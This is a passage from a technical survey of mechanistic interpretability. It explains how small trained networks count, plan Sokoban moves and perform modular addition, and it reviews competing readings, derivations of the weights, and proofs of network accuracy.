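Rates closer to −1 would leave room for higher counts, because the distances would shrink more slowly. But at −1 a fixed point switches between attracting and repelling, so a tiny change in a weight there changes the behaviour completely. Wiles and colleagues report that ordinary training repeatedly found the solution and then lost it. A simpler search, which altered the weights and kept the changes only if the network predicted better, reached n = 49.

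Wiles and colleagues point out that the network that reached 49 could also be described as an automaton with 100 states. Both descriptions fit its behaviour, but the automaton gives no reason to expect success on strings longer than those in training. If the network is counting, a b should also cancel an a wherever it comes in the string. The network that reached 16 correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb, although it had never trained on strings of that form.

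The same mechanism appears in networks trained on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. As one of them reads the b's, it counts down along one direction and up along another, in preparation for the c's. The rates are −0.725 for a and −1.42 for b in the first direction, and −0.762 for b and −1.34 for c in the second. The product of the two rates in each direction is close to 1.

Counting is this delicate because the sigmoid squeezes every number into a fixed range. A ReLU unit can instead add 1 for each a and subtract 1 for each b. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav showed in 2018 that this lets recurrent networks with ReLU compute strictly more at finite precision than those with squashing functions. The same is true of LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps.

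### Recurrent networks pruned into graphs

Primozic, who had reverse-engineered the binary adder, instead trained recurrent networks to have very few connections. The units again used a function that lets a single unit compute XOR. Training added a penalty that was nearly the same for every weight not close to zero, which pushed weights toward zero unless the task needed them. Primozic then deleted all weights below a cut-off, using the largest one at which the network still gave the right answers on tens of thousands of random inputs. The remaining weights were rounded and drawn as a graph. Most networks lost more than 90% of their weights, and much of this reduction happened thousands of training batches after the answers were already right.

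One network had to output −1, −1, 1 over and over. Its graph has only two state variables, though Primozic expected three units passing a value around in a ring. With T for 1 and F for −1, the first variable becomes T if the two old values are equal and F if they differ. The second becomes the opposite of the old first value, and the output is the old second value. Starting from TF, the pair goes to FF, then TT, then back to TF, and the outputs are F, F, T.

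Another network had to report whether the brackets it had read so far were balanced. One state counts the depth, moving by 0.04 with each bracket, and a second state flips between slightly positive and slightly negative at every step. Primozic was not sure what the second state was for, but it probably widens the margin for error. Brackets can balance only after an even number of symbols, when the depth is also even. If the flipping state rules out the odd steps, the network only has to distinguish depth 0 from depth 2, a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.04. The alternating sign in the aⁿbⁿ network has a similar effect.

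The method only partly explained a network trained on a task with four modes. One input switches the mode, and the mode determines which logical operation the network applies to the other two inputs. Primozic could identify the part of the graph that tracks the mode, but could not work out how the rest computes the answer. The next task, a miniature processor, was too hard for the networks to learn.

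### A network that plans moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three recurrent layers, each of which runs three times per move, followed by a final stage. It is far larger than the networks above, with about 800,000 weights in the final stage alone.

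Each recurrent layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value per square of the board. A kernel is a 3×3 table of weights that determines how the values around a square in one channel affect that square in another. The same kernel applies at every square and every step, so a pattern found in its weights holds across the whole board.

Taufeeque and colleagues first inspected the activations of all 96 channels and found that many store planned moves. For instance, a "box right" channel has high activations on the squares from which a box will be pushed right. They counted 20 channels for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine directions, and called these 59 the path channels. Some hold moves for the next ten steps or so and others hold later moves, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

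Labelling the channels made the kernels readable. Some weights start a path next to a box or a target. Others extend the path by one square, forwards from the box or backwards from the target. Kernels that link two directions let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a path goes straight where it can. Walls produce negative values, which the same extension kernels carry back along the path until it fades and another route can replace it. Where several directions are active on one square, each suppresses the others until only the strongest remains. These patterns are clearest in averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels show a shifted or slightly enlarged version.

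To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. In 86.3% of cases, editing the box channels made the player switch to a move the researchers had chosen. Editing the player's own channels worked only 53.2% of the time, partly because they have no influence while the player is pushing a box. To test the backtracking, the researchers forced negative values next to a fading path to be positive, which preserved the path in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

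If paths grow one square at a time and the network takes the first to connect, it should have no preference for short paths as such. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving it two unfinished paths, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares to go, it chose the shorter.

They could also explain and partly fix the network's failure on boards much larger than the 10×10 ones it had trained on. Its paths faded before they connected, as a signal does when each step multiplies it by less than 1. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15×15 to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan on one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and the activations became chaotic.

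Four networks trained from other seeds had similar channels and extension kernels, and most of them also had the competition between directions. The account is incomplete, as its authors acknowledge. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back, and the account does not explain when the player switches. Moving the player by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

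## Modular addition: one task read by several groups

In most cases so far, one team read one network or a few similar ones, so it is hard to tell which details come from the task and which are specific to the network. Addition modulo a prime number is the main exception. Since 2023, several groups have trained their own networks on this task, read them with different methods and disagreed about what they found.

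The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by p. Clock hours work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. A network for this task receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and has one logit for each of the p possible answers. Each number is a separate symbol, like a person in Hinton's family trees, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

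There are only p² pairs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others. When Power and colleagues did this in 2022, small transformers learned the training pairs quickly, but their accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until well after training accuracy had reached 100%, then rose sharply. This late, sudden generalisation is called grokking. Its timing depends on the random start. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), ten small networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked after about 320 to 760 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

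### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) published the reading that all the others respond to in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. Their transformer has one round of attention with four heads and one MLP with 512 hidden ReLU units. It uses vectors of 128 values and has roughly 227,000 weights. It made the jump after about 10,000 epochs.

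The procedure they describe turns addition into rotation. It places each number n at the angle wn on a circle, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum, and subtracting p from the sum leaves its position on the circle unchanged, because wp is k full turns.

1. The embedding replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb).
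2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights supply cos(wc) and sin(wc), which gives
   cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).
4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

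A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. When p is prime, this happens only if c is the right answer.

For example, when p = 7, the sum 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° (cosine −0.22, sine −0.97) and 4 is at 205.7° (cosine −0.90, sine −0.43). The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the point for 2, at 102.9°. The next table shows the resulting logits.

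| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads the nearest wrong answers by only 0.38. Each frequency arranges the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is far from it on another. The lead grows to 1.6 with two frequencies and 3.5 with three.

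Using several frequencies matters more for larger primes. With p = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5, its immediate neighbours about −2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, about 2.6.

### The evidence for the rotation reading

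Nanda and colleagues first took the Fourier transform of the embedding. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each frequency. In a random table, all 56 possible frequencies would have similar strengths, but in the trained one only six stood out, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. Multiplying the network's last two weight tables together gives the effect of each hidden unit on each logit, and this combined table consists almost entirely of cosine and sine waves at the same five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the table's size.

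The researchers used activations to study the multiplication in the middle. They ran the network on the pairs and measured the hidden layer's activity along the ten directions that the output weights use, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. Multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation. The researchers also fitted a formula to each hidden unit, using products of at most two sines or cosines of a single frequency. The formula explained more than 85% of the variation for 433 of the 512 units.

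They then altered the network in ways that the reading says should be harmless or harmful.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 units with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

For comparison, guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, but removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five improved the network's performance, so most of what this interpretation leaves out was noise.

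This is strong evidence about which frequencies the network uses and what its output weights do with them. The evidence for the multiplication is weaker, because a good fit to the activations shows that the products are present in the hidden layer, but not how the weights and ReLUs produce them. The ablations do not show this either, because any procedure that used the same five circles would also fail without them.

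### What happens before the jump

After working out the trained network's procedure, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to trace how it began during training. The loss with only the five final frequencies kept in the logits falls as the rotation procedure becomes usable. The loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed rises as the network comes to depend on them.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, the rotation procedure grew gradually by both measures, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure towards small weights, the networks did not grok.

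*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order of events in a simpler network with no attention. It also reports that a network which had only memorised could already answer (b, a) if it had trained on (a, b), because the network adds the vectors of the two numbers and the sum is the same in either order. Barez and colleagues describe a related explanation from 2023, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that needs smaller weights. That explanation correctly predicted that grokking could also run in reverse.

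Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested how much of the solution is present early by extracting it from the weights. He trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, some with deliberately wrong labels. For each hidden unit, he read off the main frequency and the phases (how far each wave is shifted), then replaced the weights with perfect waves of that frequency and those phases. With 30% of the labels wrong, the trained networks got 0.4% of unseen pairs right, and the copies with perfect waves got 95.8%. The second figure overstates what the networks had learned, because Swaroop supplied the perfect wave shapes. But the frequencies and phases came from the trained weights, and they were already nearly correct even though the networks got almost every unseen pair wrong.

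Computing these measures requires knowing the finished procedure, and Nanda and colleagues say that they cannot predict when a jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation procedure the Clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention proportions so that the attention layer could only add the two numbers' vectors, not multiply them. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

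For the network with fixed attention they proposed another procedure, the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle. By a standard identity, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)].

The midpoint's direction is half the angle of the sum, or the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity because opposite directions give the same doubled angle. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, which explains the name.

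Doubling an angle does not require multiplication. The function |cos t| − |sin t| stays close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, as the XOR networks that take a difference do. The resulting logit is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first factor depends on a − b and measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1 it is 0.90, so it reduces the logit only slightly. The sum 6 + 3 has the same answer, but 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so the factor falls to 0.22. Using several frequencies helps here too, because with k = 2 the same pair has a factor of 0.90.

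Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the procedures apart. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. If the network only uses the sum of the two vectors, the responses are identical and the score is 100%. Their second measure, distance irrelevance, compares how much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b to how much it varies across all pairs. A low score means that a − b accounts for most of the variation, as it should in a Pizza.

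| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. With a single circle, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts.

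Next, they blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention scored as Pizzas, and those with mostly ordinary attention scored as Clocks. The change between the two was fairly sharp, and in wider networks it came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

### How hidden units produce a product

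Neither paper fully explains how a layer of ReLUs combines its inputs into a function of a + b. He et al. worked this out for a network with 512 hidden units and p = 23, trained on all the pairs. Each unit's input weights form a cosine wave with one frequency and some phase, and its output weights form a wave with the same frequency and twice that phase. Each unit therefore receives the sum of two cosines, one for a and one for b.

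Squaring such a sum produces the product of the two cosines, since (x + y)² contains the term 2xy. A ReLU does not square its input, but it equals half the input plus half its absolute value, and the absolute value has roughly the same shape as x². The linear half cancels across units whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. The network was still 100% accurate with |x|, x² or x⁴. With x or x³, which have no part that is symmetric about zero, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing among 23 answers.

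The same spread of phases cancels most of the unwanted terms in each unit's output. For a squaring network, what survives at each frequency is cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)), much like the Pizza logit. Multiplying this out gives

½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼cos(w(2b−c)).

The network therefore also raises the scores of two wrong answers, 2a and 2b, by half as much as it raises the right one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with all three frequencies, the right answer 2 scores 1.25, the wrong answers 3 and 1 score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. Larger weights can widen the right answer's lead. This account fills in the step that Nanda and colleagues had inferred from activations, though only for a network without attention.

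### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the networks without attention all carry out a single, more general procedure. They base this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

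A prime cannot be split into smaller factors, so the theorem does not apply directly. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. In the earlier example with p = 7, the answers with positive logits are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1, then 5, 2 and 6 at k = 2, and 4, 2 and 0 at k = 3. Only the right answer, 2, is in all three sets. Hidden units with frequency k favour the answers in one such set, and adding up the logits picks out the answer that the sets share.

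The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, the number needed for the right answer to score well above the others grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, the researchers' formula gives at least an even chance that four random frequencies are enough for the right answer to outscore every other answer by 10% of its own score. When they trained networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. In networks with up to four layers, they could replace the hidden units with fitted waves and keep 100% accuracy in most of the training settings they tried. After the first layer, transformers needed waves in a + b as well as separate waves in a and b.

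Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding were the one clear exception to the logarithmic growth. They used every available frequency, about p/2 of them. Adding an embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

When the modulus had factors, as with 66, networks preferred frequencies that match exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency along with several others, and units of both kinds behaved alike. This is good evidence for the general account over the exact theorem, but it doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues. By construction, the Clock and the Pizza both combine several circles to single out one answer, so a description at that level fits both and leaves out the dependence on a − b that distinguished them.

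In a later paper from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue more specifically that the Clock does not occur naturally. They examined the hidden units' inputs before the ReLU. If each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b with the same phase, then all the units of one frequency depend only on the midpoint that the Pizza uses. They found this pattern under both fixed and ordinary attention, and in the example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published for each procedure. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within the frequency they examined, and the points filled a disc, whereas a Clock would have put them on the rim.

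They also prove that the Clock cannot arise under their assumptions, but one of those assumptions, that hidden units receive separate waves in a and b, already rules out the Clock's products. The evidence therefore comes from the measurements, which show that the two kinds of transformer are much closer than Zhong and colleagues believed, but not identical. The distributions of phases under fixed and ordinary attention are only about 0.03 apart, while the distributions of gradient symmetricity scores are 0.78 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain that ordinary attention acts as a weak extra nonlinearity, so a few hidden units already receive a wave in a + b. Most likely, both kinds mainly use the Pizza's midpoint, and ordinary attention adds a small amount of the Clock's multiplication.

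Papers from 2026 still differ in the description they use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which finds a related procedure for modular multiplication, cites the approximate Chinese remainder account as unifying the others. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the Clock as the established reading of the 2023 network and builds new experiments on it.

### What recurs across networks

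Periodic weights appear in nearly all of these studies, including some that did not set out to find them. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53 and isolated the part of their activity that they needed for the task. He then fitted a matrix that maps this activity for one input to the activity for the next input up. Once the networks had grokked, the matrix's eigenvalues, the same kind of rate that described the counting networks, had an absolute value of 1, which means that adding 1 rotates the activity without shrinking or stretching it. The method was not set up to look for waves or circles.

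All three networks used rotations to add, as many others do, but their frequencies differed. The list 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 therefore describes only one of them. He et al. trace the choice of frequency to the random initial weights. In each hidden unit, all frequencies grow at once, and the one that comes to dominate usually started relatively strong, with its input and output phases already close to matching.

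This makes comparisons that use one network of each kind hard to interpret. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's strength in a transformer and about 75% in two networks without attention, and that the transformer's frequencies differed from the others'. The difference in concentration may well come from the architecture. But the study used a single seed, so the difference in frequencies could just as easily come from the random start.

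The task doesn't fix the number of frequencies either. When Schiffman continued training with weight decay for ten times as long, the number rose towards 26, the maximum for p = 53. When he switched weight decay off after the jump, the number stayed low. Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so ten contributions of 0.1 add a tenth as much to the penalty as one contribution of 1, and spreading the computation over more frequencies reduces the penalty. The logarithmic rule of McCracken and colleagues therefore can't hold for every length of training. The number doesn't always rise, though. Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay for 40,000 epochs and found only five frequencies in use.

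The shape of the waves varies too. In Swaroop's networks, the input weights of most hidden units were close to square waves, which switch abruptly between two levels, across all 15 seeds. Swaroop suggests that ReLUs favour this shape, and networks he built by hand from square input waves were slightly more accurate than those he built from cosines. But He et al. also used ReLUs and found almost perfect cosines, so ReLUs alone cannot explain the square waves. The two studies differed in the prime, the width of the network and the share of pairs used for training. In both, the phase of a unit's output wave was the sum of its two input phases, which makes the answer come out as a + b.

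Training a network several times can also test whether a reading has missed something important. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared five networks for addition modulo 31 that differed only in their random initialization. Their logits had a correlation of 0.446, and the part the standard account left unexplained had a correlation of only 0.235. If every network had also used a second procedure, the unexplained parts should have been more alike.

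The largest uncertainty is how many networks add without using circles. Zhong and colleagues compared the Clock and the Pizza only among networks whose embeddings passed a strict test of circularity. Just 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers passed, along with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later work. The test may also exclude some networks that do use circles, because it checks for a single frequency in each of the embedding's four main directions of variation, and those directions can mix frequencies when two circles are about equally strong. The wave fits of McCracken and colleagues, which use the hidden units instead of the embedding, also suggest that periodic solutions are more common than the 34% pass rate indicates.

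## Deriving the weights in advance and proving what they do

In the readings so far, researchers started with a trained network and worked back to a procedure. For modular addition, researchers have also derived, without training a network, weights that solve the task. If training produces much the same weights, the reading no longer depends on someone spotting patterns in the trained weights.

### A formula for the weights

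Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down such weights for a network with one hidden layer, no biases and no attention. Each hidden unit squares its total instead of applying a ReLU. The two numbers, n and m, have separate sets of p inputs, with one input on in each set. With w = 2πk/p, a hidden unit of frequency k has these weights:

- cos(wn + φ₁) from the input for the first number, n
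- cos(wm + φ₂) from the input for the second number, m
- cos(wq + φ₃) to the logit for each answer q

Together, the units cover every frequency. Each unit has its own random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and its third phase must be φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

Squaring the unit's total produces several waves, one of which is cos(w(n+m) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying this wave by the output weight gives ½cos(w(n+m−q) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃), plus another wave. The rule for φ₃ makes the phases in this term cancel, so every unit contributes ½ to the right answer whatever its random phases are. For wrong answers, the contributions from different frequencies cancel. The other terms all keep some combination of random phases, so they mostly cancel across units. With 10,000 units, the useful term adds up to 5,000 for the right answer, while each of the others typically comes to less than 100.

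In He and colleagues' networks, the waves for the two numbers had the same phase, so the networks also raised the scores of the wrong answers 2a and 2b. Gromov avoids this by giving each number's wave a separate phase.

Gromov then trained networks of this design on addition modulo 97. Their weights became periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was close to zero in most units. The trained weights were noisier than pure cosines. The networks still reached 100% accuracy with fewer hidden units than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. The formula also works with ReLUs in a wider network, although Gromov had no proof of this.

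The same approach gives weights for any task that adds a function of n to a function of m. For n² + m², for example, n² and m² replace n and m in the input waves. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers, and a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar weights. Gromov had no formula for multiplication, although networks can learn it. For n³ + nm² + m, training also failed, with accuracy on unseen pairs never rising above 1% even when 90% of the pairs were in the training set.

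### Why training prefers cosines

Gromov's formula shows that cosine weights can solve the task, but other weights can too. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes a lookup-table network. It has two hidden units for each pair of numbers, and their outputs cancel unless the input is that pair. This network is always right, and its weights contain all frequencies equally. The paper also explains why training produces cosine weights instead.

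Morwani and colleagues' explanation uses the margin, which for one input is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit. A network's margin is the smallest of these over all inputs. In a squaring network, doubling every weight multiplies the margin by eight, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks of the same size. They measure size by cubing the length of each hidden unit's list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and adding up the cubes. By an earlier theorem, if training minimises the loss plus a penalty on size, the margin approaches the largest possible value for the network's size as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

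Morwani and colleagues prove what the networks with the largest margin look like. They assume a prime p greater than 2, a squaring network with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, and a dataset of all p² pairs. Under these assumptions, each active hidden unit in a largest-margin network has cosine weights of a single frequency, with phases satisfying φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear in the network. The weights have the same form as Gromov's, but here the form follows from maximizing the margin.

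The smallest margin is hard to maximise directly, so the proof first averages the margin over all pairs and replaces the highest wrong logit with the mean of the wrong logits. The result is a sum over hidden units, so the best network consists of the best individual units. A Fourier transform shows that a unit's contribution depends on a product of three strengths at each frequency, one for each of its three sets of weights. A unit therefore contributes more if its weights are concentrated on one frequency. If it splits them evenly between two, each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls to 0.35 of the single-frequency value and the two together give only 0.71 of it.

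The next step is to combine single-frequency units into a network where every pair has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. The earlier example with p = 7 did this when it used all three frequencies, since every wrong answer then scored −0.5. In such a network, the smallest margin equals the average. No network's smallest margin can exceed the best possible average, so this network is optimal, and any other optimal network must consist of the same kind of units. For p = 71, a lookup table of the same size has a margin of about a sixth of the maximum.

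Morwani and colleagues trained a squaring network with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 71, with a small penalty on the size of the weights. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, each unit had almost all its strength in one frequency, and all 35 frequencies appeared. The theorem doesn't cover a ReLU network trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, but the units in such a network still had about 90% of their strength in one frequency.

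The theorem is less successful at predicting how many frequencies a network uses, since the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only five. It does match the networks closest to the ones it describes, which have one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. McCracken and colleagues found every frequency in those networks. The theorem also assumes that training has reached the best possible weights on all the pairs, so it does not explain how a network trained on 30% of them gets the rest right.

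The same method works for parity, which is XOR extended to more inputs. In the best networks, the weights on the relevant inputs are equal in size and those on the irrelevant inputs are zero. For XOR with inputs of −1 and +1, this gives one unit that computes (x₁ + x₂)² and another that computes (x₁ − x₂)². Subtracting the second from the first gives 4x₁x₂, which is positive when the inputs match and negative when they differ.

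### Predicting weights from word statistics

These derivations depend on the symmetry of the tasks, which ordinary text lacks. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how the first steps of training change the weights of a small language model. The model has attention layers but no MLPs, and it represents each word by its own value instead of compressing the vocabulary into shorter vectors. Each table of weights, except those for position, therefore has a row and a column for every word, and each entry links two words.

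Training starts with weights close to zero, so the model gives every word the same probability of coming next. The first correction to the output table depends on how much more or less often each word follows another than it would if all words were equally likely. For a vocabulary of V words, the entry for words i and j is

P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/V,

where P(i) is the frequency of word i and P(j|i) is how often j comes straight after it. After s steps with a learning rate of η (the size of each step), the output table is approximately sη times this bigram table.

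The value tables, which determine what attention passes on, start to change only once the output table is nonzero, so they grow roughly as (sη)². The tables behind the attention scores depend on both the value and output tables and grow as (sη)⁴. Their predicted patterns combine the bigram table with a context table, which records the words that tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, and an interchangeability table, which records the words that tend to follow the same words. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the bigram table links "red" to "truck", the context table links "fish" to "pond", and the interchangeability table links "happy" to "sad".

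Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and compared its weights with the predictions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.005, no similarity fell below 0.998 in 100 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.05, all the similarities were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. This agreement lasted much longer than the theorem guarantees. For this model at the lower learning rate, the guarantee covers only about five steps.

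However, the model had not learned much English by then. Its loss fell from 8.00, the loss from guessing evenly among 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 210. A similarity of 0.7 also means the predicted pattern accounts for only about half of a table's squared size.

Im and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The model's design does not allow a direct comparison of weights, so they compared the correlations between words. Early in training, these correlations closely matched the predictions in almost every layer. They then gradually diverged from them, starting in the earlier layers.

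### Saphra's objection to final weights

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who look only at a finished network easily mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. Saphra compares such accounts to just-so stories about how the leopard got its spots. A structure in the final weights may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, or may be a side effect that the network never uses. Ablations help, but they can mislead because they put the network into states it did not encounter in training.

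In an example from Saphra's own research, co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. This suggested that training had led them to different solutions, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage on the way to the other. The researchers therefore looked at checkpoints and found that the models most typical of each cluster became more firmly part of it during training. This supported the idea of separate solutions, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

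Saphra recommends repeating any analysis on several checkpoints, but accepts that the final weights are enough to support simple claims, such as the claim that a unit responds to a particular property. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people can't understand why anything works if they don't understand the model's origins.

The objection is strongest against claims about why a network has a particular structure. The weights of the 1986 symmetry network detect symmetry however they came about. But Hinton's untested explanation for why no unit encoded the first person's sex could be plausible but wrong. In Primozic's adder, the two extra waves that nearly cancel might be left over from earlier in training, and checkpoints could help show whether they are.

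The margin theorem answers part of the objection, because it derives the cosines from the task and the penalty on size. But it describes only the ideal end point, where nothing useless remains. Real training stops earlier, so the theorem can't identify useless structure that remains in a trained network. Im and colleagues explain how structure arises, but only at the beginning of training. Nanda and colleagues came closest to what Saphra recommends, by tracing the rotation procedure through training.

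### Proving how often a network is right

Trained weights only approximate the ones that theory predicts, so these results guarantee nothing about a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an interpretation of a network's trained weights to prove a minimum accuracy for that network without running it on every input.

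Their task, Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K numbers. They mostly used four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible sequences. They trained 151 transformers from different seeds, each with a single attention head and no MLP. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

On this reading, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the sequence 12, 30, 31, 20, the 31 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and the 30 gets almost all the rest. In the weights, the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores rises with the size of the number and is about 600 times as strong as the next. Position hardly matters, since removing its effect on attention left the average accuracy at 99.93%.

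To turn this reading into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a figure from the weights. They proved that for any network of this design, the figure cannot exceed the true accuracy. The length of the proof is then roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They wrote 102 programs, including these four:

| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
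|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
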